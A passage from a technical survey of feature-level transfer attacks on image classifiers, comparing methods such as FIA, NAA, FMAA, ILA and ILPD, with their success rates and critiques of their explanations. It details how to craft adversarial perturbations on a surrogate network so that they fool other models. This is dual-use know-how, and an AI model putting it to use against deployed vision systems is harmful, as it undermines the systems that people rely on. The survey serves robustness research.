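NAA computes the average gradients once, before the attack begins, and then searches for the image that minimises the total attribution of the layer:

Σ_j (a_j(x_adv) − a_j(x′)) · IA_j

Here IA_j is the average gradient for feature j. The activations for the black image are constant, so they do not affect the search, and the loss reduces to FIA's with IA_j as the weights. The standard form of NAA therefore differs from FIA only in averaging over dimmed images instead of masked ones. Even this distinction is not exact, because Zhang, Wu and colleagues say they implement the average in the manner of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

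In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, NAA beat FIA whenever the surrogate and victim were different networks. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NAA fooled Inception-v4 85.0% of the time and FIA 83.2%. The gap was much larger against an Inception-v3 trained on perturbations from several networks, which NAA fooled 50.5% of the time and FIA 36.1%. Over all four surrogates, NAA's lead averages about 3 percentage points on ordinary victims and 10.5 on adversarially trained ones. Saturation in the surrogate does not obviously explain why the benefit is concentrated in adversarially trained victims.

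In their most informative ablation, they split the loss into features with positive shares and features with negative shares, and multiply the negative part by a factor γ. Success rates rose as γ approached 1 and fell above 1, so raising the features that count against the class seems to help as much as lowering those that support it. This helps explain why NRDM, which rewards changing features in either direction, is a weaker attack.

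They also passed the shares through a logarithm, a square root, a square or an exponential before adding them up. No combination did better than leaving the shares alone. The logarithm result bears on a gap in the evidence for FIA, because the FIA paper did not test a loss that uses only the signs of the gradients. The slope of log(A_j) with respect to the feature is 1/(a_j(x_adv) − a_j(x′)). The average gradient cancels out of this slope, so with a plain logarithm it determines only whether the attack lowers or raises a feature. This version did worse, which suggests that the size of the gradient is useful too, but the comparison is not clean because the logarithm also puts extra weight on features that have barely changed.

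### Masking patches

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch*, keep FIA's loss and averaging but object to its masks. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so removing scattered pixels leaves most small details recoverable. FIA drops each pixel with probability 0.3, so the chance that all 25 pixels of a 5 × 5 detail disappear together is 0.3²⁵, which is practically zero. If the surrogate relies on that detail in a way that other models do not, this reliance affects all 30 gradients and averaging does not remove it. The scattered black pixels also add noise.

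The Random Patch Attack divides each copy of the image into square patches, selects each patch with a fixed probability, normally 0.3, and multiplies the selected patches by random values between 0 and 1. Successive copies use patches with sides of 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels. A detail about the size of a patch then changes as a whole in some copies, so its gradient should vary enough to average out. The patches stay small so that the object remains recognisable.

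With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the attack fooled Inception-v4 85.7% of the time, compared with 83.5% for FIA. The largest gain on ordinary victims was from ResNet-152 to Inception-ResNet-v2, where the success rate rose from FIA's 77.4% to 85.7%. The attack averages over 60 copies and FIA over 30, which may account for some of the improvement. An ablation with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate is better evidence that the patches themselves help, because mixing all four patch sizes worked better than using only single pixels.

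### Updating the weights during the attack

FIA and NAA both fix their weights before the attack starts. He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, object that the image changes at every step, so the weights gradually cease to describe it. Their attack, FMAA, computes a new averaged gradient at each step and adds it to a running total:

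β_{t+1} = λ · β_t + G_t / ‖G_t‖₁

G_t is the layer gradient averaged over 30 masked copies of the current adversarial image, and β replaces FIA's fixed weights in the loss. The formula is the same as that of MI-FGSM, applied to the feature weights instead of the pixels. (He and colleagues write G_t as the gradient of the training loss. Combined with the rest of their algorithm, the gradient of cross-entropy would push features the wrong way, so the formula makes sense only with the logit or with the sign reversed.)

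The running total is essential to FMAA. Without it or masks, the weights at each step would be only the current layer gradient, and the method would become an ordinary output-level attack, as FIA does for its first step when its weights are the raw gradient. In tests by He and colleagues with λ from 0 to 4, success rates peaked for λ between 1.0 and 1.5 and were lower with no momentum or larger values.

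He and colleagues settled on λ = 1.1, a value above 1, so older gradients gain weight over time. By the tenth step, the gradient from the clean image counts about 2.4 times as much as the newest one (1.1⁹ ≈ 2.4). FMAA can therefore be seen as starting from FIA's weights and adjusting them. A feature that supports the class throughout the attack contributes to all ten terms of the total, while one that supports it at only one step contributes to a single term. He and colleagues suppose that the persistent features belong to the object and that other networks share them.

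With Inception-v3 as surrogate, FMAA fooled Inception-v4 90.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for FIA. This improvement counts against one explanation of FIA's success, that fixed weights keep the attack from following the surrogate's later layers too closely, because FMAA does follow those layers, in a damped way, and transfers better. However, FMAA computes 30 gradients at each of ten steps, or 300 per image, which is ten times as many as FIA uses for its weights.

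### A path that stays near the image

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *DANAA*, return to NAA's path and replace the straight line from black with a crooked one that starts at the photograph. At each step the image moves by

Δx = lr · sign(∂F/∂x) + noise

where lr is a step size, the noise is Gaussian, and the method clips the result to the perturbation budget. DANAA adds up the layer gradients along this path and uses the sum as NAA uses its average. Jin and colleagues call the path adversarial because it follows the signs of the gradient, as an attack does, and they argue that it yields more accurate estimates of importance. They take over the zero-covariance assumption from NAA without a new argument for it.

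The settings cast doubt on how adversarial the path is. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, a hundred times the step size of 0.0025. On the usual pixel scales, that much noise pushes most pixels to the limit of the perturbation budget in a single step. The path is therefore mainly a series of noisy copies of the photograph that drift slightly along the gradient. Averaging over these copies could well suppress the surrogate's peculiarities because, as the FIA paper argues, those peculiarities vary from copy to copy. The drift may still help, since the chosen step size did better on nearly all victim models than one ten times smaller.

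Using adversarial images crafted on Inception-v3, DANAA fooled Inception-v4 86.8% of the time, compared with 83.0% for NAA. It also led by 1.6 to 9.0 percentage points on five adversarially trained target models. These results fit poorly with the saturation explanation. If NAA worked because its path left the saturated region around the photograph, a path that stays within the budget, as DANAA's does, should lose the benefit. In the example, a would stay near 4 and its gradient would stay at zero. DANAA's results suggest that averaging over a suitable variety of images matters more than leaving the saturated region.

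NAA's advantage over FIA is smaller in the same experiments. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, Zhang, Wu and colleagues found an average lead of 12.0 points on the five adversarially trained victims, while Jin and colleagues, who used 15 steps instead of ten, found a lead of 5.6. Repeated baselines in this literature should be read with some caution, however, because the two papers report 84.1% and 9.2% for the Feature Disruptive Attack from ResNet-152 to Inception-v4. A gap that large probably means that something went wrong in one of them.

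### Looking past the surrogate's own features

All the averages so far are meant to remove the surrogate's peculiarities by disturbing the image at random or moving it along a path. *Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more direct method, the Black-box Feature Attack (BFA). According to the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues (a different team), BFA runs an ordinary iterative attack on the surrogate and computes its weights from the intermediate images. The aim is to suppress "white-box" features, which the surrogate in particular relies on, and strengthen "black-box" features, which matter for other networks.

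Using partly attacked images makes sense because I-FGSM overfits to the surrogate, so it should damage the surrogate's own features early. The features that still support the true class in these images are then more likely to be ones that other networks also use. This is an inference about why the method works, and it could fail if the attack destroyed the shared features just as quickly.

BFA also changes FIA's loss to treat positive and negative factors separately. BFA has the highest average score of the feature-level attacks in the benchmark, which attributes the result to this separation. That explanation is hard to reconcile with NAA's finding that equal treatment of positive and negative shares works best. The benchmark compares complete attacks, so its scores do not show whether BFA's result comes from the new loss or the new weights.

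### Taking several steps in feature space

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)*, argue that earlier feature-level attacks amount to a single step in feature space along the direction of importance, however many times they update the pixels.

The reason is easiest to see in FIA. Its loss is the feature map multiplied by a fixed set of weights, so the gradient with respect to the layer-k features is the same at every step. The pixel updates only move the feature map further in that one direction, even though the surrogate's response changes along the way. In the toy network of the first section, part of the push to (0, 2) was wasted because both ReLUs had already switched off.

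P2FA perturbs the feature map directly, in several steps guided by feature importance. It then inverts the result by searching for an image whose feature map is close to the perturbed one. Several steps in the same direction would be equivalent to one long step, so the benefit presumably depends on the direction changing between steps. FMAA also addresses the problem of a fixed direction, by revising its weights between pixel updates.

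The attacker can set a feature map to any values, but few such maps correspond to an image within the pixel budget, so inversion can realise only part of the planned change in the final image. Taking more steps also does not by itself separate shared features from those specific to the surrogate. Liu and colleagues assume that networks have critical features in common and present P2FA as a more efficient way to disrupt them. However, if the importance estimates favour a feature that only the surrogate uses, P2FA will disrupt that feature more efficiently too.

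### The layer remains a separate choice

These changes improve how features are ranked or moved once the attacker has chosen a layer, but they don't help choose it. The Random Patch Attack takes its layers from FIA, and DANAA takes its from NAA. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (NAA) and He and colleagues (FMAA) each picked layers by hand for every surrogate. On Inception-v3, NAA attacks the Mixed_5b block, while FMAA attacks an earlier convolution, Conv_4a.

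Choosing a layer from the weights would have been difficult. FIA scales its weights to unit length and FMAA divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values, so both discard differences in overall gradient size between layers. NAA's exact shares keep their scale, but their total is the same at every layer.

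## Rival accounts: class structure and displacement in feature space

Two lines of research try to explain why attacks on some layers transfer better than attacks on others, without using the gradient of the surrogate's logit at those layers. According to the first, a good layer already separates the classes but does not yet reflect the surrogate's own way of computing its output. According to the second, a good layer has a feature map that the attacker can move far in a harmful direction.

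### Moving one image's features towards another's

In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues introduced the Activation Attack, which is targeted. The attacker picks a photograph z of the class that the victim should output and minimises

‖f_k(z) − f_k(x_adv)‖₂

using ten momentum steps. The backward pass starts at layer k, so the layers above it have no influence on the perturbation.

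The layer sweeps used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a perturbation budget of about 18/255. The surrogates were VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, a deep convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The best DenseNet-121 layer was the last one before the final classifier, and the best VGG-19 layer was the ninth of sixteen convolutions. ResNet-50 gave the chosen label to 75.1% of the images perturbed using the DenseNet-121 layer and 55.6% of those perturbed using the VGG-19 layer, compared with 42.5% and 37.7% for a targeted MI-FGSM on the same surrogates. The curve of success against depth had the same shape for each victim, so an attacker could look for the best layer using a stand-in victim.

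To explain the curves, Inkawhich and colleagues measured the average angle between the feature maps of image pairs, both within a class and across classes. The best layers separated the classes well, but the layer with the widest separation was not always the best. Perturbations from the better layers also tended to change the pixels less but move the image further along the two directions in which clean images vary most. Inkawhich and colleagues concede that none of this is conclusive.

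On ImageNet, by contrast, early and middle layers of DenseNet-121 transferred best, and no layer separated the classes well. The targeted success rate against ResNet-50 was 2.6%, about the same as for MI-FGSM (2.3%). Even on the surrogate, the attack reached its target only 20.1% of the time. With a thousand classes, moving an image towards one photograph of a class in feature space evidently does not guarantee that the network will assign the image to that class.

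In the paper's *Supplemental Material*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues then reversed the procedure. Using networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they chose a layer from the surrogate's class separation and the perturbation distances before attacking the victims. The chosen layers beat MI-FGSM on every victim, and with DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 as surrogates, targeted success was 10 to 13 points higher on average. The measurements suggested three candidate layers for VGG-19, and they chose the one that had performed best on CIFAR-10. The cleanest test is therefore MobileNet-v2, which they had not used as a surrogate before. Its chosen layer also beat the other attacks. But they did not test every remaining layer, so the results show only that the measurements can find a good layer, which may not be the best one.

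### A classifier for each layer and class

A second paper, *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020), by Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, replaces the single target photograph with a model of the whole class. For a given layer and class, they train a small classifier on the surrogate's feature maps. It has two hidden layers of 200 neurons and outputs the probability that a feature map comes from that class. Their Feature Distribution Attack (unrelated to the Feature Disruptive Attack, which has the same initials) then changes the image to raise this probability for the target class.

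There are three versions. The plain one maximises the target-class probability. The second also lowers the probability of the original class, which requires another auxiliary classifier. The third adds a reward for moving the feature map away from its starting point:

p(target | f_k(x_adv)) + η · ‖f_k(x_adv) − f_k(x)‖₂ / ‖f_k(x)‖₂

A sweep requires an auxiliary classifier for every combination of layer and class, so Inkawhich and colleagues limited it to ten ImageNet classes. They used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and counted only images that both surrogate and victim had classified correctly. The third version performed best. At each surrogate's best layer, its targeted success averaged 34% from DenseNet-121, 18% from ResNet-50 and 2.3% from VGG-19. The best layer was the end of the third of four blocks in DenseNet-121, the fifth of six units in the third group of ResNet-50, and the fourteenth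 of sixteen convolutions in VGG-19. As in the earlier paper, the shape of the curve did not depend on the victim.

They then trained classifiers for all 1,000 classes at the best layers of the two stronger surrogates. These are the targeted success rates, in per cent:

| Surrogate and victim | MI-FGSM (targeted) | Target class only | Minus original class | Plus feature movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
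| DenseNet-121 to VGG-19 | 1.4 | 15.5 | 21.7 | 29.0 |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 2.2 | 18.1 | 23.4 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 2.9 | 12.6 | 15.9 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-19 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 10.2 | 15.9 |

Adding a term that rewards movement in feature space, regardless of class, roughly doubles the success of the plain version. This is surprising because the term's weight, η, is only one millionth. A likely reason is that the gradient of the class term almost vanishes once the auxiliary classifier is nearly certain of the target. Since the momentum update divides each gradient by its size, even a tiny movement term can then determine most of the update's direction.

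The class term matters even less in untargeted attacks. Inkawhich and colleagues tried lowering the original class's probability, moving the features as far as possible, and doing both. Doing both was generally best, but lowering the probability alone often did worse than MI-FGSM. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, moving the features without the class term was best by a small margin. That objective is the same as NRDM's apart from a constant factor.

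### From the task to the model

Inkawhich and colleagues explain the sweep by how the features change across layers. Early layers build features that any network would need for the task. Once these features capture the classes, the remaining layers process them in ways specific to the network. An attack at too early a layer therefore has no class features to target, and one at too late a layer targets features peculiar to the surrogate.

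They suppose that the targeted success curve peaks where one kind of feature gives way to the other. On its own, this assumption would be circular, because the transition is meant to explain the peak. They therefore use the auxiliary classifiers to look for independent signs of the transition.

The first check measures how well each layer's auxiliary classifiers agree with the full surrogate network. It compares their ten class probabilities on 500 images using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Agreement is low in early layers and high in late ones. In all three networks, the best layer for transfer is just before agreement begins to rise steeply.

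To measure class separability, they count how many very small attack steps an image needs before an auxiliary classifier is 99.9% sure of a given class. If an image of a goose needs 40 steps to reach that confidence for hippo and 5 to reach it for goose, the separability is 35. They find that the best layers are highly separable. VGG-19's features are much less separable than those of the other two surrogates, and DenseNet-121's are generally the most separable, which matches how the three models rank as surrogates.

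Two further observations support this account. In DenseNet-121, heat maps for the auxiliary classifiers cover large areas of the image in early layers, but around the best layers they narrow to regions that also matter at the output. Inkawhich and colleagues also trained auxiliary classifiers on the victims. They found that perturbations from the surrogate's last layers changed its own late features most but often not the victims', while perturbations from the best layers raised the target-class probability throughout both networks. The higher probability in the victims partly restates the success rates, because a victim that outputs the target label must have a high target probability in its last layer.

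### How far this counts against the gradient view

The best layers to attack are therefore separable but not closely tied to the surrogate's output. This is evidence against choosing a layer by its influence on the logit, because the last layers are the most closely tied to the output, yet attacks on them do not transfer best.

It is weaker evidence against using the logit's gradient to choose features within a layer. The Feature Distribution Attack also follows a gradient at layer k, but of an auxiliary classifier's output instead of the surrogate's logit. The two gradients could point in similar directions even where the outputs disagree, and Inkawhich and colleagues did not compare them. FIA averages the logit's gradient over masked images to remove the surrogate's peculiarities, and training a new classifier on the same features may also remove them.

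The agreement measure is also ambiguous. An auxiliary classifier with two small hidden layers may disagree with the full network at an early layer because it cannot extract the class from raw features. In that case, the rise in agreement would show where the classes become easy to read, not where the features become specific to the surrogate. With only three surrogates, it is hard to tell whether the best layers fall at the transition by chance.

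The table's low figures for MI-FGSM understate how well attacks on the output can transfer. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) argues that simple targeted attacks had seemed weak mainly because researchers stopped them after too few iterations. All of the attacks in the table ran for ten iterations. With more, an attack that just raises the target class's logit transfers very well, and Gu and colleagues describe it as competitive with the state of the art. It also needs no extra training, whereas the Feature Distribution Attack uses auxiliary classifiers, which is why *Everywhere Attack* (2025) classes it as resource-intensive.

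Part of the difference comes from the loss. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracks logits during attacks from ResNet-50 to VGG-16. Under cross-entropy, the target's lead over the other classes grows rapidly in the first few iterations, while under the logit loss it keeps growing and the attack transfers much better. So the surrogate's output does contain information that transfers, which counts against the view that the last layers are too specific to one model. This objection applies less to the comparison between layers, since every layer received the same ten steps. But a single transition layer may not fully explain transfer either, because *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020) reports two to three times the success of existing feature-space methods by attacking several layers together.

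### The Intermediate Level Attack

The displacement account leaves classes out of the feature-space objective. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, by Huang, Katsman and colleagues, starts from the observation that an ordinary attack transfers much better than random noise, so the attack's direction must be roughly right, even if it is not the best for transfer. Larger perturbations also tend to work better. Enlarging a perturbation in pixel space makes it more visible, but the same pixel budget can produce feature displacements of very different lengths.

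The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA) has two stages. It first runs an ordinary attack to get an adversarial image x′ and records how far the feature map moved:

v = f_k(x′) − f_k(x)

This displacement v is called the guide. The second stage starts again from the clean image and searches within the same pixel budget for an image x″ that maximises

v · (f_k(x″) − f_k(x))

Huang and colleagues call this product the projection loss because dividing it by the length of v gives the projection of the new displacement onto the guide. The loss has the same form as FIA's, but its weights are a displacement instead of an averaged gradient.

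In the toy network, suppose the first stage moves the feature map (2, 1) by v = (−0.4, 0.1). The projection loss is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 for a displacement of (−0.5, 0.5) and 0.32 for (−0.8, 0). The second ranks higher under ILA because it is longer and closer in direction to v. The first ranks slightly higher under the logit's gradient because it lowers the logit by 1.25 instead of 1.2.

Huang and colleagues compared 20 steps of an ordinary attack with ten steps of the same attack followed by ten steps of ILA. They report the target model's accuracy after the attack, so lower is better. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate on CIFAR-10, I-FGSM left GoogLeNet with 58.6% accuracy, and ILA reduced this to 35.8%. The improvement over MI-FGSM was smaller, from 45.1% to 37.7%. On ImageNet, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ILA starting from TAP lowered the accuracy of Inception-v4 from 21.5% to 16.3%.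 Choosing one layer and a direction therefore helped even though TAP already maximises feature movement over many layers.

A more flexible loss that rewards length and direction separately lowered accuracy by about one more point, but the best balance between the two terms differed between victim models and took a lot of tuning to find.

### Choosing the layer at the last peak

ILA's rule for choosing a layer needs no victim. The attacker runs ILA at each candidate layer in turn. For each resulting image x″, the attacker computes a disturbance ratio at every layer j of the surrogate:

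‖f_j(x″) − f_j(x)‖₂ / ‖f_j(x′) − f_j(x)‖₂

A ratio of 2 means that ILA moved the features at layer j twice as far as the ordinary attack did. Plotting the ratios against depth gives one curve per attacked layer, and many of the curves have a peak. The rule is to attack the latest layer whose curve has a peak.

These are the results with I-FGSM as the first stage, numbering the candidate layers from zero:

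| Surrogate | Final layer | Layer chosen by the rule | Best for transfer | Best for fooling the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| SENet-18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| GoogLeNet | 12 | 9 | 3 | 11 |

SENet-18 is a variant of ResNet-18 that learns to rescale its channels. The rule picks the best layer for three surrogates, but for GoogLeNet it picks a layer six positions away from the best. That layer is worse by at most 1.3 points of victim accuracy, so GoogLeNet seems to have at least two good layers far apart. With the Carlini–Wagner attack as the first stage, the rule's layer was up to 7.3 points worse than the best one. But those figures vary in steps of about one point, which suggests they come from only about a hundred images.

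Huang and colleagues noticed the pattern on the same networks they used to support the rule, so the three matches are not independent confirmation. The best layer also depends on the first-stage attack and the victim model. When FGSM supplied the guide on ResNet-18, the best layer was the final one against SENet-18, layer 5 against DenseNet-121 and layer 4 against GoogLeNet. If the transition from task-specific to model-specific features alone determined the best layer, changing the guide or the victim model should not affect it.

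The two accounts still partly agree on which layers work best. Layer 6 of DenseNet-121 comes just after the third block, where the Feature Distribution Attack also worked best. Layer 4 of ResNet-18 is the third of four groups, and the best layer of ResNet-50 was also in the third group. The exception is the Activation Attack, which on CIFAR-10 worked best at the end of DenseNet-121's fourth block.

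The last column of the table shows that in every case the best layer for fooling the surrogate is later than the best layer for transfer. On ResNet-18, ILA at layer 4 left the surrogate with 7.6% accuracy, so it fooled the surrogate less than ILA at layer 5 (1.8%) or plain I-FGSM (3.3%). This is a problem for any method that scores layers by the harm an attack does to the surrogate, because a score that accurately predicted damage to the surrogate's logit could still point to the wrong layer for transfer.

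### Angle and linearity

Huang and colleagues use three effects that change with depth to explain why a particular layer works best. They first define the best transfer direction as the perturbation that fools the most networks in a large set. They approximate it with a perturbation that fools all four of their CIFAR-10 models, then compare the displacement it causes at each layer of the surrogate with the one caused by the I-FGSM perturbation. The angle between the two displacements shrinks with depth, so the I-FGSM displacement is a more accurate guide in later layers.

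To test this, they used the perturbation that fools all four models as ILA's guide. Transfer improved, mostly in the early layers, where I-FGSM's guide had been least accurate. This fits the explanation, but some improvement was almost certain because they built the new guide using the victim models.

The second effect concerns the decision boundary, the surface in feature space where the network's label changes. ILA in effect treats this boundary as flat and perpendicular to the guide. This approximation also improves with depth, because later layers have fewer non-linearities between them and the output.

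The third effect works in the opposite direction. At the last layer, the surrogate's boundary is exactly flat. Transfer depends on the boundary that a large group of networks would draw by majority vote, which Huang and colleagues argue is less likely to be flat there. If so, an attack at a very late layer fits the surrogate's boundary too closely. This idea is hard to make exact because the other networks classify images, not the surrogate's feature maps, so two images with the same feature map could receive different votes.

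They tested the third effect by adding three linear layers near the end of ResNet-18, with or without non-linear activations between them. As the explanation predicts, transfer from the late layers fell off less when the activations were present, but the experiment covers only one network.

On this account, the last peak marks the best compromise between a late layer, where the guide and the flat approximation are more accurate, and a layer where ILA produces a large displacement that I-FGSM did not. The rule still depends indirectly on a gradient, because I-FGSM generates the guide by following the gradient of the surrogate's loss.

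### Length and direction

Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, keep ILA's second stage but build the guide from every step of the first-stage attack instead of just the last. For each step t they record the feature displacement d_t and the surrogate's loss l_t. They then fit a linear model that predicts the loss from the displacement:

minimise Σ_t (w · d_t − l_t)² + λ‖w‖²

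The method uses the fitted weights w as its guide. A linear model's weights are its gradient, so w is a kind of gradient of the loss at layer k, estimated from the path of the attack instead of by backpropagation. The method is therefore closer to the gradient view than its origin in ILA suggests.

But the method's success does not seem to come from predicting the loss accurately. Small values of λ, the constant that penalises large weights, let the model fit the losses closely but gave poor success rates on both the surrogate and the victims. Very large values did nearly as well as the best one (79.38% compared with 79.55% on CIFAR-100). With a very large λ, w points in the direction of Σ_t l_t d_t, the sum of the displacements weighted by loss. If only one step is used, this is ILA's guide.

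With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 0.03, the average success rate over ten ImageNet victim models was 25.3% for I-FGSM, 56.5% for ILA and 60.4% for the new method, later named ILA++. Li and colleagues found that a guide from the first ten steps of I-FGSM worked better than one from 100 steps, even though 100 steps transferred better without ILA. They suggest that early steps overfit less to the surrogate. ILA++ moved the features further than ILA but raised the surrogate's loss slightly less. Both methods did best at the same layers.

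In a follow-up, *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether the length or the direction of the displacement is responsible for transfer. They first removed the reward for length by dividing the displacement by its own length in the loss. At a budget of 16/255, this reduced the average success rate on ten victim models from 88.6% to 31.5%, below the 48.4% of I-FGSM. At 4/255, the rate fell from 30.6% to 14.4%, still slightly better than I-FGSM. Moving the features in the right direction is therefore not enough, at least for large budgets.

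Then they kept the reward for length but replaced the guide, fitting the linear model to randomly noised images instead of the steps of an attack. At a budget of 8/255, these guides moved the features further than I-FGSM did (an average distance of up to 2,078, compared with 1,921). But they fooled the victims less often (at most 21.3%, compared with 27.5%), so distance alone is a poor predictor of transfer.

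At 16/255, however, the noise-based guides reached a 51% success rate, slightly above I-FGSM. The fit accounts for how much each noisy image raises the loss, so these guides are not entirely random. When Guo and colleagues added the noise directly to the feature map, the rate at 16/255 dropped to 35%. They suggest that such displacements may not correspond to any real image, which would make them misleading guides.

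### Shrinking the displacement

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, by Li, Guo and colleagues, objects to the two-stage design because a displacement can have a large projection onto the guide even when it veers off to the side. They examined this on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-19 surrogate and a VGG-19 victim that shared its lower layers. ILA's displacement had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the guide, but it raised the victim's loss less than shorter displacements exactly along the guide.

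An attacker cannot simply stretch the guide, because no image within the pixel budget may produce the longer displacement. Intermediate-level perturbation decay (ILPD) approaches the problem from the other end. At each step it takes the current feature displacement, divides it by a factor γ, and passes the result through the upper layers. It then changes the image to maximise the loss of this shrunken version:

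J(g(f_k(x) + (f_k(x_adv) − f_k(x)) / γ), y)

Here g stands for the layers above k. If the shrunken displacement is already harmful, the image's real displacement goes γ times as far in the same direction. Setting γ = 1 gives an ordinary iterative attack. The recommended range for γ is 2 to 10.

ILPD also uses the gradient near the clean feature map even when the attack has moved the image's features far from it. In the toy network, once an attack has pushed the feature map from (2, 1) to (0, 2), both ReLUs are off and the gradient is zero. With γ = 5, the upper layers receive (1.6, 1.2) instead, where the gradient is still (1.5, −1).

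Li, Guo and colleagues connect this to gradient alignment. By the chain rule, the gradient at the pixels depends on the lower layers, the pattern of active ReLUs in the upper layers, and the error in the predicted probabilities. In ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, they replaced either the surrogate's ReLU pattern or its output error with the victim's during the attack. Each replacement improved transfer considerably. The output error mattered more in the early iterations, and the ReLU pattern mattered slightly more by the end.

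As an attack proceeds, the surrogate becomes more confidently wrong than the victim, and their gradients become less aligned. Shrinking the displacement in feature space makes the surrogate's predictions less wrong and so more like the victim's. ILPD kept the gradients better aligned, especially after the first 20 iterations, and raised the success rate by four points after 100 iterations. The experiment used a single architecture, which made it possible to swap ReLU patterns, so it does not show how much each factor matters between different architectures, such as a ResNet and a transformer.

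They also argue that ILA's guide is approximately the gradient of the loss at the clean feature map, which would make ILA in effect a gradient method. Their derivation uses a first-order expansion of the loss, which gives only the change in loss along the guide. The gradient can also have large components in other directions. The guide and the gradient point in the same direction only if the first-stage attack moves the features straight along the gradient, which an attack that can change only pixels will not generally do.

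ILPD relates more clearly to the gradient view. As γ grows, the point where it computes the gradient approaches the clean feature map. In the limit, it weights features by the raw gradient of the loss on the clean image, much as the raw-gradient version of FIA uses the gradient of the logit. ILPD therefore lies between an ordinary iterative attack and one with fixed gradient weights. On ImageNet, it worked best at γ = 10, the largest value tested.

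With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 8/255 and 100 iterations per attack, ILPD averaged a 57.1% success rate over 13 ImageNet victims, compared with 47.0% for ILA++, 46.4% for NAA and 22.4% for I-FGSM. ILPD also did better than ILA in the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, raising the victim's loss from 4.08 to 4.54 while moving the surrogate's features a shorter distance. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that longer displacements make an attack transfer.

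The choice of layer mattered little. On ResNet-50, ILPD averaged more than 53% at each of the first eleven positions, from the opening layer to the third unit of the third group. At the opening layer it reached 53.1%, which beat every competing attack in the main comparison. That layer is little more than one convolution, so shrinking the displacement there is nearly the same as shrinking the perturbation in the image. Most of ILPD's advantage may therefore come from computing gradients close to the clean image, and the intermediate features may add only a few points.

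## Whether gradient sizes can be compared between layers

Choosing a layer by gradient size would let the attacker skip the layer sweeps and auxiliary classifiers described in the previous section, but only if gradient sizes were comparable between layers. Two networks can give identical outputs for every image but have layer gradients of very different sizes.

### Rescaling a layer

For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so multiplying one layer's weights by c and dividing the next layer's by c leaves every output of a ReLU network unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) use this fact in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to argue that the flatness of the loss around a trained network cannot by itself explain why the network does well on new data, since rescaling changes the flatness but not the outputs. This also works for convolutions, and for layers with biases if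 the first layer's biases are multiplied by c too. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) restates the result in a more general form, where each layer's weights can have their own positive factor as long as the factors multiply to one.

Dinh and colleagues study gradients with respect to weights. The consequence for feature maps, worked out here, is that the feature map between the two layers becomes c times as large and its gradient c times as small. Take a network with one feature per layer and an input of 2, and rescale it with c = 10:

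| Weights | Activations | Logit | Layer gradients | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 0.5 | 2, 6 | 3 | 1.5, 0.5 | 3, 3 |
| 10, 0.3, 0.5 | 20, 6 | 3 | 0.15, 0.5 | 3, 3 |

In the first network, the gradient is three times as large at the earlier layer as at the later one, while in the second it is more than three times as large at the later layer. In a deeper plain network, suitable scaling factors can put the intermediate layers in any order of gradient size.

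However, rescaling does not change the attacks. I-FGSM uses only the gradient at the pixels, which is 1.5 in both networks. FIA at a given layer also produces the same image in both, because the overall size of FIA's weights has no effect. The best layer for transfer is therefore the same in both, although ranking the layers by gradient size gives opposite orders in the two networks. At most one of these orders can be right, and the gradients do not show which.

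Dinh and colleagues make a similar point about input gradients, whose size depends on how the user preprocesses the image. The perturbation budget at least sets a unit for pixels, but there is no agreed unit for feature maps.

Single channels can also be rescaled, so gradient size alone can be misleading even within a layer. FIA avoids this problem because its loss multiplies each weight by the feature itself. If a channel's activations grow tenfold, its gradient shrinks tenfold, and its term in the loss keeps the same relative size. NRDM does not correct for scale in this way, so a channel with larger activations counts for more in the distance it maximises. Gradient weights therefore have this advantage over plain distance regardless of which features the victim shares.

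### The same total at every layer

Multiplying the gradient by the activation removes the effect of rescaling, but it gives no basis for choosing between the layers, because the total is 3 at both layers in both networks (last column of the table).

This holds for any ReLU network without biases. Let g be the part of the network above layer k. Multiplying its input by α multiplies its output by α, so g(α f_k) = α g(f_k). Differentiating both sides with respect to α, and setting α = 1, gives

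Σ_i f_{k,i} · Δ_{k,i} = l

where l is the logit. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove the corresponding result for pixels. The extension to feature maps is immediate, because the layers above k are themselves a network without biases. In the toy network of the first section, the total is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × (−1) = 2 at layer k and 4 × 0.5 + 0 × 2 = 2 at the next layer.

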